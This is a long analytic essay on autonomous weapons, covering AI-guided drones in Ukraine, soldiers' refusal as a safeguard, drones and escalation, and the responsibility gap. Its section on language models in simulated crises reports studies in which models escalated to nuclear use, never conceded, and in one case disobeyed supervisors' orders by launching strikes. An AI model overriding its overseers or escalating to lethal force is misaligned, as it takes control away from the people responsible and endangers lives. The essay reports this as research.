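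Automated final guidance lets each pilot hit more targets. Pilots often lose the radio link as a drone descends or nears a jammer, but software can fly the last stretch using the drone's camera. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that this raised the success rate from around 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and that crews needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

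Bondar's figures come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with companies, some of which make the technology. In these figures, a strike within a "reasonable radius" counts as precise enough. She also writes that guidance makes success three to four times as likely, although a rise from 15 to 75 percent would be fivefold. The numbers are best read as informed estimates by people who have used or sold these drones.

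Even rough figures show why armies want the software. A simple attack drone costs a few hundred dollars. Suppose it costs $500 and hits 15 percent of the time, while a guided one costs $700 and hits 75 percent of the time:

**piloted to the end: $500 ÷ 0.15 = about $3,300 per hit**

**with final guidance: $700 ÷ 0.75 = about $930 per hit**

A pilot who flies 20 missions a day would score three hits in the first case and 15 in the second. He would also need less skill. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day.

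In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI-guided drones to make up at least half of its purchases in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025), but Ukraine does not seem to have published the share it reached. In 2026 the defence ministry announced that AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold that year (Defense Daily, *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*). A tenfold rise from a very small share could still leave most drones without AI guidance. The ministry has also run large trials in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. Such trials measure hit rates better than interviews do, because every drone faces the same task.

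Jamming pushes armies towards autonomy, but they can also keep a pilot in control by using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which gives an enemy no signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones have gone from about a fifth of those used by Ukraine's National Guard to 70 percent.

### Choosing the target or choosing the area

A drone with final guidance is not an autonomous weapon if a person picked its target. The Ukrainian Kolibri drone, described in UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*, draws rectangles around possible targets on the pilot's screen. Once the pilot confirms an attack on one of them, the drone homes in on it even if it loses contact. The person still makes one decision per target. In the identity, guidance mainly raises deaths per engagement, because more drones hit their targets.

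A drone that searches for targets independently lets one human decision lead to more attacks, which is what Russell fears. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says an operator can guide a drone to an area, where it looks for a target by itself if contact fails. He doubts that operators will disappear soon, because a drone sent 200 kilometres alone might go wrong on the way and attack friendly troops or civilians.

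The two kinds of drone are hard to separate. The HARM missile and the Harpy differ clearly in how long they can search, but many possible weapons fall between them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), Scharre says the acceptable limit on time and area depends on the target and its surroundings.

The software may be even harder to separate. A program that can mark every vehicle on a pilot's screen already has much of what it needs to choose one as a target. An army with a million drones that require a pilot's approval to attack might need only a software update to remove that requirement. The drones would still make mistakes. According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), the military analyst Rob Lee says that Russia already uses AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, and that automatic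 target recognition still produces many errors. An army that wants to hit only soldiers therefore has a strong reason to wait for better software, while an attacker who doesn't care which people in a city die has much less.

Ukraine had not reached that point when Bondar wrote. She found that people still decided whether to attack, and that groups of drones that communicate and adapt together existed only in small experiments.

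### People who might say no

Russell also warned that autonomous weapons are well suited to repression, because they are "immune to bribery or pleas for mercy". Soldiers ordered to shoot their fellow citizens may refuse. In February 1917, men of the Volynsky Regiment in Petrograd obeyed an order to fire on demonstrators and killed dozens. The next morning they refused to fire again, killed their captain and went to other barracks to recruit more soldiers. By evening tens of thousands had joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days.

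In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. A court martial sentenced him to five years in prison. His refusal did not stop the attack, because other officers were willing to take his place. In June soldiers of the 38th Army shot their way into the city, killing many civilians.

Some simple arithmetic shows when refusal is likely to matter. Suppose each person refuses an unlawful order with probability 20 percent, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.8 multiplied by itself once for each person:

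**ten people: 0.8¹⁰ = about 11 percent**

**a thousand people: 0.8¹⁰⁰⁰ = practically zero**

On average, 80 percent of soldiers obey, whether the group has ten or a thousand. If the attack needs everyone, a thousand soldiers are a far better safeguard than ten. But most massacres do not need everyone. If 700 of the thousand are enough, the attack is practically certain to go ahead, because about 800 will obey. If seven of the ten are enough, the chance is 88 percent. The larger group is then the weaker safeguard, because the share who obey is more likely to be close to 80 percent.

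Whether a real soldier refuses to shoot depends partly on what other soldiers do. In Petrograd, one unit's refusal encouraged others, so a minority could start a series of refusals that ended the killing. Fear of punishment discourages refusal, and a soldier who sees everyone around him shooting may also be less likely to refuse. A large force gives refusal more chances to start and spread, but it also lets commanders deter the rest by punishing the first to refuse.

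If the attack needs only one operator, the chance that he obeys is 80 percent. If the ruler can ask three people in turn, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. He could do better still by choosing a fanatic from the start. A ruler who needs a thousand soldiers has to take them roughly as they are, but anyone who needs only one person can usually find someone willing. This seems to be the strongest version of Russell's point about repression.

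Human involvement can still fail badly as a safeguard. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, often using machetes and clubs. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by attacking civilians with drones in Kherson province. The pilots attacked people they could see on a screen. Russia denies targeting civilians.

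Arkin would add that his ethical governor could refuse every unlawful order it recognised, which is more than anyone can expect of soldiers. It would be a safeguard against officers who don't control the software, but would do little against a government that does, because the government could remove the governor.

### Armed groups and criminals

Groups that cannot raise an army have the most to gain from weapons that need few people. Kallenborn knew of no armed group with a true swarm, but he reports that Islamic State made more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul. In January 2018, thirteen drones made of plywood and tape attacked two Russian bases in Syria. The Russian military said it had stopped them all without injuries, while a rebel group claimed to have destroyed an air-defence launcher worth about $400 million, a claim Kallenborn could not confirm.

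Terrorists can get many drones fairly easily, but *Swarming Terror* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) argues that using them together is considerably harder. Similarly, Scharre thought in 2017 that governments could keep advanced military drones from terrorists but could do nothing about crude autonomous weapons made from hobby drones.

A common objection to worrying about terrorist attacks with small drones is that terrorists already have easier ways to kill, such as driving a car into a crowd. In 2016 a man with a lorry killed 86 people in Nice. If each drone that hits kills one person, and 15 percent hit, killing 86 people would take about 570 drones. Even if guidance in the final approach raised the hit rate to 75 percent, it would take about 115. A reader of *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a LessWrong post, makes the same objection and expects individuals to use drones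 mainly to assassinate prominent people.

This is a good argument against the film's scenario but a weaker one against drones in general. In October 2023, drones struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, and killed at least 89 people, many of them soldiers' relatives. The Syrian government blamed terrorist groups, and nobody claimed the attack. The attackers did not need hundreds of drones because each carried a more powerful charge than the drones in the film. Drones can also fly over barriers that stop a lorry, and their operators can escape and attack again. Someone who would never accept death or prison might be willing to kill from several kilometres away.

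The evidence on how fast armed drones have spread is patchy. In 2016, Horowitz counted more than 90 militaries and armed groups with some kind of drone, almost a dozen of which had armed ones. Kallenborn later cited a count of 95 countries with military drones, which leaves out armed groups and includes unarmed aircraft. Comparing the two totals would not give a rate of growth because they count different things. Individual cases are more informative. Mexican cartels now drop explosives from drones, and fighters in Sudan and Myanmar use them too. Some of these groups adapt civilian drones, while others get military ones from governments.

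The World Economic Forum article proposed that states should stop such groups from turning civilian products into very large numbers of weapons. Ukraine's experience suggests this would be difficult. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 despite China's ban on selling it key drone components. Its engineers also rely heavily on open-source computer vision software, which a criminal could download too. A cartel has nothing like Ukraine's factories or foreign support, so controls on parts might keep it from making 100,000 drones, but probably not from making a hundred.

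## Whether unmanned and autonomous weapons make force easier to choose

Weapons that need few operators put few of their owner's people in danger. This could affect how often governments decide to use force, which is the first factor in the identity for counting deaths. People still make each decision, but if they choose force more often because they have drones, the drones have affected the death toll, contrary to the causal claim.

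### Casualties and public support

Many people turn against a war when their own soldiers die in it. Political scientists call this casualty aversion, and it gives elected leaders a reason to avoid wars or end them early. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that armed drones may make it politically easier for states to use force, because an attack seems less risky to the attacking state.

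The American record seems to fit this. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 57 covert air strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under George W. Bush and 563, most of them by drones, under Barack Obama. But Obama had many more armed drones than Bush, and nobody knows how many raids or bombing runs he would have ordered without them.

Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested the argument with survey experiments on more than 3,000 Americans. Each participant read about a fictional conflict in which American forces would use drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops, chosen at random. The goal also varied between fighting terrorists, a humanitarian intervention, restraining an aggressive state, and helping an ally against a threat at home. Support was higher with drones for all four goals, but the increase was fairly small, about the size of the effect of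 gender. Walsh and Schulzke thought the increase would seldom be enough to tip public opinion in favour of a war.

A small increase in support matters more when the public is closely divided. A hypothetical increase of four percentage points from using drones would turn 48 percent support into a majority but leave 30 percent far short of one. Drones may also sway leaders more than voters. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites studies that found American presidents and security officials more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Presidents have ordered many drone strikes in secret, and in those cases public opinion could restrain them only afterwards, if at all.

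It is less clear that concern for soldiers explains the survey results. Participants may assume that a government uses ground troops in a different kind of war from one it fights with drones. When researchers repeated the experiment but told participants that the choice between drones and ground troops had depended on the weather, support did not differ. Italians, Poles and Germans also preferred drone strikes in surveys, but telling them about the reduced risk to soldiers did not significantly change their answers. They may have had other reasons for their preference. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, a book about public attitudes, lists greater accuracy and less danger to civilians among the attractions of drones.

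Governments could fight without losing soldiers even before they had armed drones. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, mostly from high altitude, and lost nobody in combat. Some wars may also be worth fighting. Walsh and Schulzke raise the possibility that weaker inhibitions about using force could make humanitarian interventions easier. A government that won't risk its soldiers to stop a massacre might be willing to send drones, so using force more often does not always mean more deaths.

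### When an enemy shoots down a drone

Drones may make leaders readier to use force but also readier to let an attack go unanswered. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the second effect "remote-controlled restraint" and tested it with wargames. He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander about a crisis between two fictional countries, one of them an American ally. The other country had just shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. The rest of the scenario was the same for every team.

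None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended air strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, a show of force, or fighter escorts for later flights, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Even these teams chose targets to limit casualties and avoid a wider war.

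Seven teams is a small sample, but the split between them would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, those three could be any of 35 equally likely combinations. Only one combination matches the three teams that lost a crew, so the chance of such a perfect split is about 3 percent.

The wargames can't separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of its crew dying, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers and varied whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. On average, officers wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. But everyone in the wargames and the survey had military experience, and a president may worry more about voters.

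Real incidents give some support to his argument. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But governments do not always respond with force when a crew is killed. North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed all 31 people on board. Richard Nixon sent a large fleet to the area but did not order an attack.

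The best-known drone case is from 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk that cost about $130 million. The World (2022) attributes the lack of a wider war to the aircraft being a drone. Donald Trump gave the same reason at the time. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that it would have made a big difference if they had. The United States responded with a cyber attack. But by Trump's own account, the loss of the drone nearly led to a US attack on three Iranian sites. He was ready to bomb them and called off the strike ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He thought this disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone.

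In December that year, a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States blamed an Iran-backed militia and bombed it two days later, killing about 25 of its fighters. Five days after that, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general. The same president responded far more violently to one death than to the loss of a $130 million aircraft. But relations had worsened in the meantime, and supporters of the militia had attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, so the death may not explain the whole difference.

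### More incidents and milder responses

If governments rarely retaliate for the loss of a drone, their enemies have less reason to avoid shooting one down. An Iranian commander said that his forces could also have hit an American patrol aircraft carrying 35 people near the Global Hawk, but chose not to. Lin-Greenberg accepts that leaders may be more likely to shoot down drones if they expect no retaliation, and found this in another of his wargames. He also expects a state to show less restraint if it keeps losing drones, especially if it has few of them.

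In an earlier version of his paper, Lin-Greenberg (2018) argues that drones make states use force more often but help them limit escalation. In an interview with Space Daily about his later book, he says that states are more willing to use drones in disputes and less likely to retaliate when they lose a drone. The book describes drone incidents as "new rungs on the escalation ladder" because they let governments confront each other without necessarily leading to wider military action.

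Whether this makes war more or less likely overall depends on the size of each effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country flies 20 crewed missions a year near a rival's border. The rival shoots down 5 percent of the aircraft, and 2 percent of the shootdowns lead to war. With drones, the country flies 100 missions, the rival shoots down 10 percent, and only 0.2 percent of the shootdowns lead to war:

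**crewed aircraft: 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.02 wars a year**

**drones: 100 × 0.10 × 0.002 = 0.02 wars a year**

The risk is one war in 50 years either way, although the drones cause ten shootdowns a year and the crewed aircraft cause one. If the country flew 200 drone missions instead of 100, the risk of war would double. Someone who looked only at how calmly the two governments handled each shootdown would miss that increase.

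The aircraft in Lin-Greenberg's wargames were also unarmed. When a drone kills someone, the other side has a reason to retaliate, even though the government that sent the drone has lost nobody. The American drone strike that killed Soleimani put no American pilot in danger, but Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Hours later an Iranian air-defence crew, on alert for an American counter-attack, mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

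All of this concerns remotely piloted weapons. Making a drone autonomous does not make its pilot safer, because the pilot is already far away. Autonomy could still lead governments to choose force more often, because they would need fewer trained pilots and could send drones where jamming would otherwise stop them. Its more distinctive effect in a crisis is to let weapons respond before anyone has time to think.

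### Reactions at machine speed

Trump called off strikes on Iran ten minutes before they were due. If two countries let their weapons fire automatically at anything that fires at them, the first exchange of fire might be over before either leader hears about it. Something similar happened on financial markets on 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply within minutes, partly because automated trading programs were reacting to one another's sales. Prices began to recover after a futures exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but no equivalent authority can stop both armies in a war at once.

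*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame that RAND researchers ran about a future crisis in Asia between countries with autonomous forces. The speed of these forces led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons to show resolve, which would leave less time to reconsider as a crisis worsened. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially attempts to de-escalate. They also thought that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than unmanned ones. Because this was a single game with imaginary weapons, it can show how unintended escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

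Stanislav Petrov's decision to dismiss a warning of five American missiles in 1983 shows that a person with a few minutes to think may question an alarm. Procedure required him to report an attack to his superiors. His doubt was reasonable even before anyone knew that sunlight on clouds had caused the warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a surprise attack was 1 in 100,000 each night, and that the new system gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. False alarms would then outnumber real ones by 100 to 1. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms usually showed only a few, the odds against a real attack would rise to about 10,000 to 1.

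A programmer could have put the same reasoning into the computer, which would have reached Petrov's conclusion faster than he did. But somebody would have had to work out beforehand that an attack with five missiles made no sense. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat Petrov's decision as an act of disobedience and ask whether military AI systems could allow such disobedience. Human judgement is not a dependable safeguard either. Petrov believed that another officer on duty that night might well have reported an attack. Their superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, but with very little time.

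Shorter decision times may also affect wars that start without a nuclear alarm. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the superpowers kept smaller Cold War conflicts from becoming a war between themselves partly because they had hours to decide and ways to talk to each other. They expect autonomous systems and shorter decision times to make it harder for great powers to restrain the smaller allies they arm. They say that their judgements about the direction of the risk should not be read as estimates of its size.

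An automatic attack would also be hard to explain afterwards. If an officer fires by mistake, his government can name him, question him and publish what he said. Fujimoto and Benz report an argument by Chris Meserole, an expert on AI policy, that a crisis would be exceedingly difficult to calm if an accident with a military AI system looked like an act of aggression. The government using the system might not know why it had fired, so it could not convincingly promise to prevent another accident.

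### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces might also ask AI systems for advice during a crisis. Researchers have studied this by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival countries. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, in simulations where each country could negotiate, invade, launch cyber attacks or use nuclear weapons. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five showed some escalation, which was sometimes sudden and hard to predict, and most used serious violence or nuclear weapons, though rarely. Companies have long since replaced those models, but Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study of 12 newer ones by Xu and colleagues, in which better reasoning did not reduce the risk and some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

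In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast what its opponent would do, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first.

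At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. At most, models reduced their level of violence.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. Still, officials who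 had tested this model only in crises without a deadline would have badly misjudged its behaviour.

Payne also gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more severe than the model intended. Only the side responsible knew that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of limited strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war.

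These results are weak evidence about what governments would do, partly because the rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A large enough lead won the game. A player who wanted to win had little reason to concede, and the nuclear strikes killed no real people. The models may have refused to concede because of how they reason, because of Payne's scoring rules, or both.

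Real leaders also have advisers, allies and families, and they may be frightened. Payne suggests that the models used nuclear weapons so readily because they do not feel the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers that human leaders' restraint may look stronger than it is because no crisis has yet put enough pressure on it. Comparing the models with people playing the same game would help. Max Lamparth and colleagues made such a comparison in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and, in Payne's summary, found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts. But the experts were also playing a game, and Lin-Greenberg warns that low stakes may make people take more risks in a wargame than they would in a real crisis.

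Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His simulation is more useful as a warning about the advice they give. An officer who asks a model for options under time pressure may get very different ones from those the same model offered in a calm exercise. Payne does not claim to know how often that would happen, since he ran only 21 games with three models that newer ones would soon replace.

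### Why both sides might deploy

Governments that know about these dangers may still deploy autonomous weapons, because each is afraid of being the only one without them. A simple game shows how this can happen. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to deploy fast autonomous weapons or to hold back. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second how good it is for B:

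| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each choose whether to deploy the weapons, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A country does best if it alone has the weapons and worst if only its rival has them. If both deploy, neither gains an advantage, and both have to pay for the weapons and live with the risk of an accidental war. If B holds back, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by deploying, and the same is true of B. So both deploy and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

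Like the boat owners in Morrow's fishery, the two governments can end up in this position without being malicious or misinformed. Fighting elsewhere may add to the pressure. Kempkey and colleagues think that smaller wars speed up military competition in AI because they test weapons and let every government see which ones worked.

Now suppose that deploying alone pays only 2.5 instead of 4. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and only 2.5 by deploying, so neither country has a reason to break an agreement that both are keeping. But if A expects B to deploy, A should still deploy, because 2 is better than 1. The outcome therefore depends on trust. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, A can expect:

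**holding back: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p***

**deploying: 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p***

Holding back is better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds, so a government that is 60 percent sure of its rival's good faith should deploy.

Inspections could bring about this change. Suppose inspectors have a 75 percent chance of discovering a secret deployment in time for the other country to deploy too. A country that cheats then gets 4 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest, an average of 2.5. Inspections also raise the average for a country that keeps its word while its rival cheats, from 1 to 1.75. With these figures, holding back becomes the better choice once *p* is above one-third, so the two countries need much less trust. If inspectors had less than a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat, deploying alone would yield more than 3, and both countries would deploy again.

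The numbers in the game are invented, and some governments would rank the outcomes differently. Two navies may both be better off if both have automatic missile defences than if neither does. In that case they face no dilemma and have no reason to agree to a ban. The game applies to weapons that make both sides less safe when both have them, and governments may disagree about which weapons those are.

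Verification has worked for some weapons because inspectors could measure them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will escalate a crisis. An army could also wait until inspectors leave to install software that lets its drones attack without an operator's approval. Fujimoto and Benz propose that states agree to let inspectors see some of the code, training data and logs of their military systems, and that researchers study whether monitoring the computing power behind those systems would help. They acknowledge that persuading states to be this open looks almost impossible now, because a country that shows inspectors how its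 weapons work may also show an enemy how to defeat them.

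## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully

Some governments will probably deploy autonomous weapons whatever their rivals promise, and eventually one of these weapons will kill people it should not have. According to the blame claim, only people, never weapons, are responsible for killing. Several philosophers agree that the weapon is not responsible, but argue that in some cases no person is either.

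### A radar on a hospital roof

In a hypothetical case, a major wants to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars before her side's aircraft arrive. She releases a loitering munition that will search 400 square kilometres for two hours and dive onto any radar whose signal matches a stored list. Her staff have checked the area and know of one hospital there, which has no radar as far as anyone knows. But enemy soldiers put a military radar on its roof during the night. The munition detects the radar, destroys it, and kills twelve patients and a nurse.

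The munition worked as its makers said it would, and the major obeyed the law when she released it. A pilot who saw the hospital and attacked without warning would probably have broken the law. Under international humanitarian law, a hospital that soldiers misuse generally keeps its protection until the attacker gives a warning and allows reasonable time for the misuse to stop. Even then, the expected harm to patients must not be excessive. The enemy commander also broke the law, since armies may not use hospitals to shield military equipment, but that doesn't settle whether anyone on the major's side is also to blame.

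### The responsibility gap

Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which explains what the machine will do. If someone uses a candle properly and burns his house down, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because users have no reason to expect that.

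Matthias thinks this arrangement fails for machines that learn. Some office towers have lifts that adjust themselves to the flow of people. Suppose one leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering would not remove all such errors, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

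By this standard, the major's munition creates no gap. She could not predict where the enemy would put a radar, but she knew from the manual that the munition would attack any radar on its fixed list of signals. Matthias's problem requires a different munition. Suppose its software learns from earlier missions which signals come from real radars and which from decoys. Radars on large flat roofs have nearly always been real, so the software now favours them. Nobody at the factory or in the army has noticed.

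Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the gap to argue against such weapons. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would be too costly. His argument has four steps:

1. Armies may fight only in ways that allow someone to answer for the people they kill, especially civilians.
2. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, neither its programmers nor the officer who sent it can fairly answer for its choices.
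3. The weapon can't answer for them either.
4. Therefore armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow supports the first step by arguing that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody has to take responsibility for killing them. He says their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts can't prosecute war crimes if nobody is responsible for them. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

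Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. They might have warned the army that the munition can't recognise hospitals, in which case the army accepted that risk. They also did not program the munition to favour flat roofs. He compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

The major seems a better candidate. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for the shells that miss, and Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are similar enough to artillery for the same rule to apply. However, if a weapon makes its own choices, the major's orders influence what it does but don't determine it. Punishing her would mean holding her responsible for a preference that she didn't give the munition and didn't know about.

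The munition was destroyed when it exploded. Even if it had survived, Sparrow argues, nobody could punish it unless it could suffer in a way that people found morally serious. An army could dismantle it, but the nurse's family would hardly think justice had been done. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. If engineers did build a machine that could suffer like a person, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

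Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices, so their commanders don't fully control them, but are too young to be fully responsible. He expects that for the foreseeable future autonomous weapons will also be too independent for commanders to fully control, but not fully responsible for what they do. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he thinks faster combat and vulnerable radio links will push armies to drop the requirement.

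### Answering for the choice to release it

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the example of child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Nobody doubts that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the people those children killed. Someone who gives a dangerous tool to a person who isn't competent to use it is negligent, and is responsible for the result. Simpson and Müller accept that in other cases there can be nobody to hold responsible. Their example is the murder of a toddler by two ten-year-old boys in England in 1993, if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. That case differs from Kony's because no adult had armed the boys and sent them out to kill.

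This also weakens the excuse that nobody could predict what the weapon would do. A man who drops bricks from a bridge onto a motorway can't predict which car he will hit, but nobody excuses him. Unpredictability excuses people only if they had no reason to expect it. An army that fields a munition with changing preferences, and doesn't check what those preferences have become, has taken a risk it knew about. The most serious fault may therefore lie with the officials who approved the munition, not with the major. She would have much less excuse if she released another after hearing about the hospital.

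Turning this into a criminal conviction is harder. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Command responsibility doesn't fit well either. Commanders are guilty under it if they knew or should have known that their troops were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, which a munition can't do. It makes more sense to judge the major directly for choosing that weapon, area and time, as one would if she had ordered an artillery barrage.

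Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that dividing responsibility among people at different levels of the military chain of command can solve the problem. In the hospital case, those people could include whoever tested the munition, whoever allowed it to keep learning, and whoever told the major it was ready.

In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Galliott (2015) applies the "guns don't kill people, people kill people" argument to robots. He is a robotics researcher who once supported the campaign for a ban. When more than 12,000 people signed an open letter calling for one, he replied that "no robot can really kill without human intervention", because programmers and engineers build the system, and a commander, a military and a government decide to use it.

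This is also true of landmines. There are always people whose conduct an investigator can examine, but that doesn't show that any of them did wrong. In the original case, with the fixed list of signals, thirteen people in the hospital died even though everyone Galliott mentions may have behaved reasonably.

Michael Robillard, a military ethicist and Iraq war veteran, gives a more careful version in The New York Times' *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* (2018). He asks readers to imagine a group of people carrying out a weapon's program by hand, doing exactly what the software does at each step. Anyone looking for the culprit would examine the institution that designed and ran the procedure, and Robillard thinks we should do the same with software. The Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), a post on Oxford's practical ethics blog, summarises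 his view as "no killer robots, just us". Robillard worries that talk of weapons acting without human control will let programmers and commanders escape blame, much as Pitt warned that people blame machines for their own choices.

The learning munition is a harder case for Robillard because nobody wrote the rule about flat roofs. He could answer that somebody decided to let the rules change without review. He admits that dividing responsibility among the members of an institution can be difficult, but says the same difficulty arises with the Challenger disaster or the BP oil spill.

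*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) also calls Sparrow's position incoherent for saying that a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. This objection seems to overlook a middle ground. A six-year-old decides to throw a stone, and we don't hold her responsible as we would an adult. Simpson and Müller have the better reply to Sparrow, because they allow for this middle ground and deny only that it excuses the humans involved.

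### When everyone was careful

Suppose the ministry had tested the learning munition thoroughly and regularly reviewed its preferences, and the major had checked the area, but the munition still hit the hospital. Simpson and Müller think that nobody may be to blame in such a case, and that this can be acceptable. They compare weapons with bridges. If a seven-ton lorry brings down a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is at fault. If a bridge falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is at fault. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a bridge that nobody could reasonably have been expected to make stronger, nobody is to blame.

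They call the reliability a system must have its "tolerance level". For a munition, this might be an error rate. Suppose regulators accept one attack on a protected site per 1,000 attacks. A munition with this error rate still has about an 18 percent chance of attacking at least one protected site in 200 attacks. One destroyed hospital therefore doesn't show that the munition is defective, just as one patient's hallucinations don't show that an anti-malaria drug is unacceptable.

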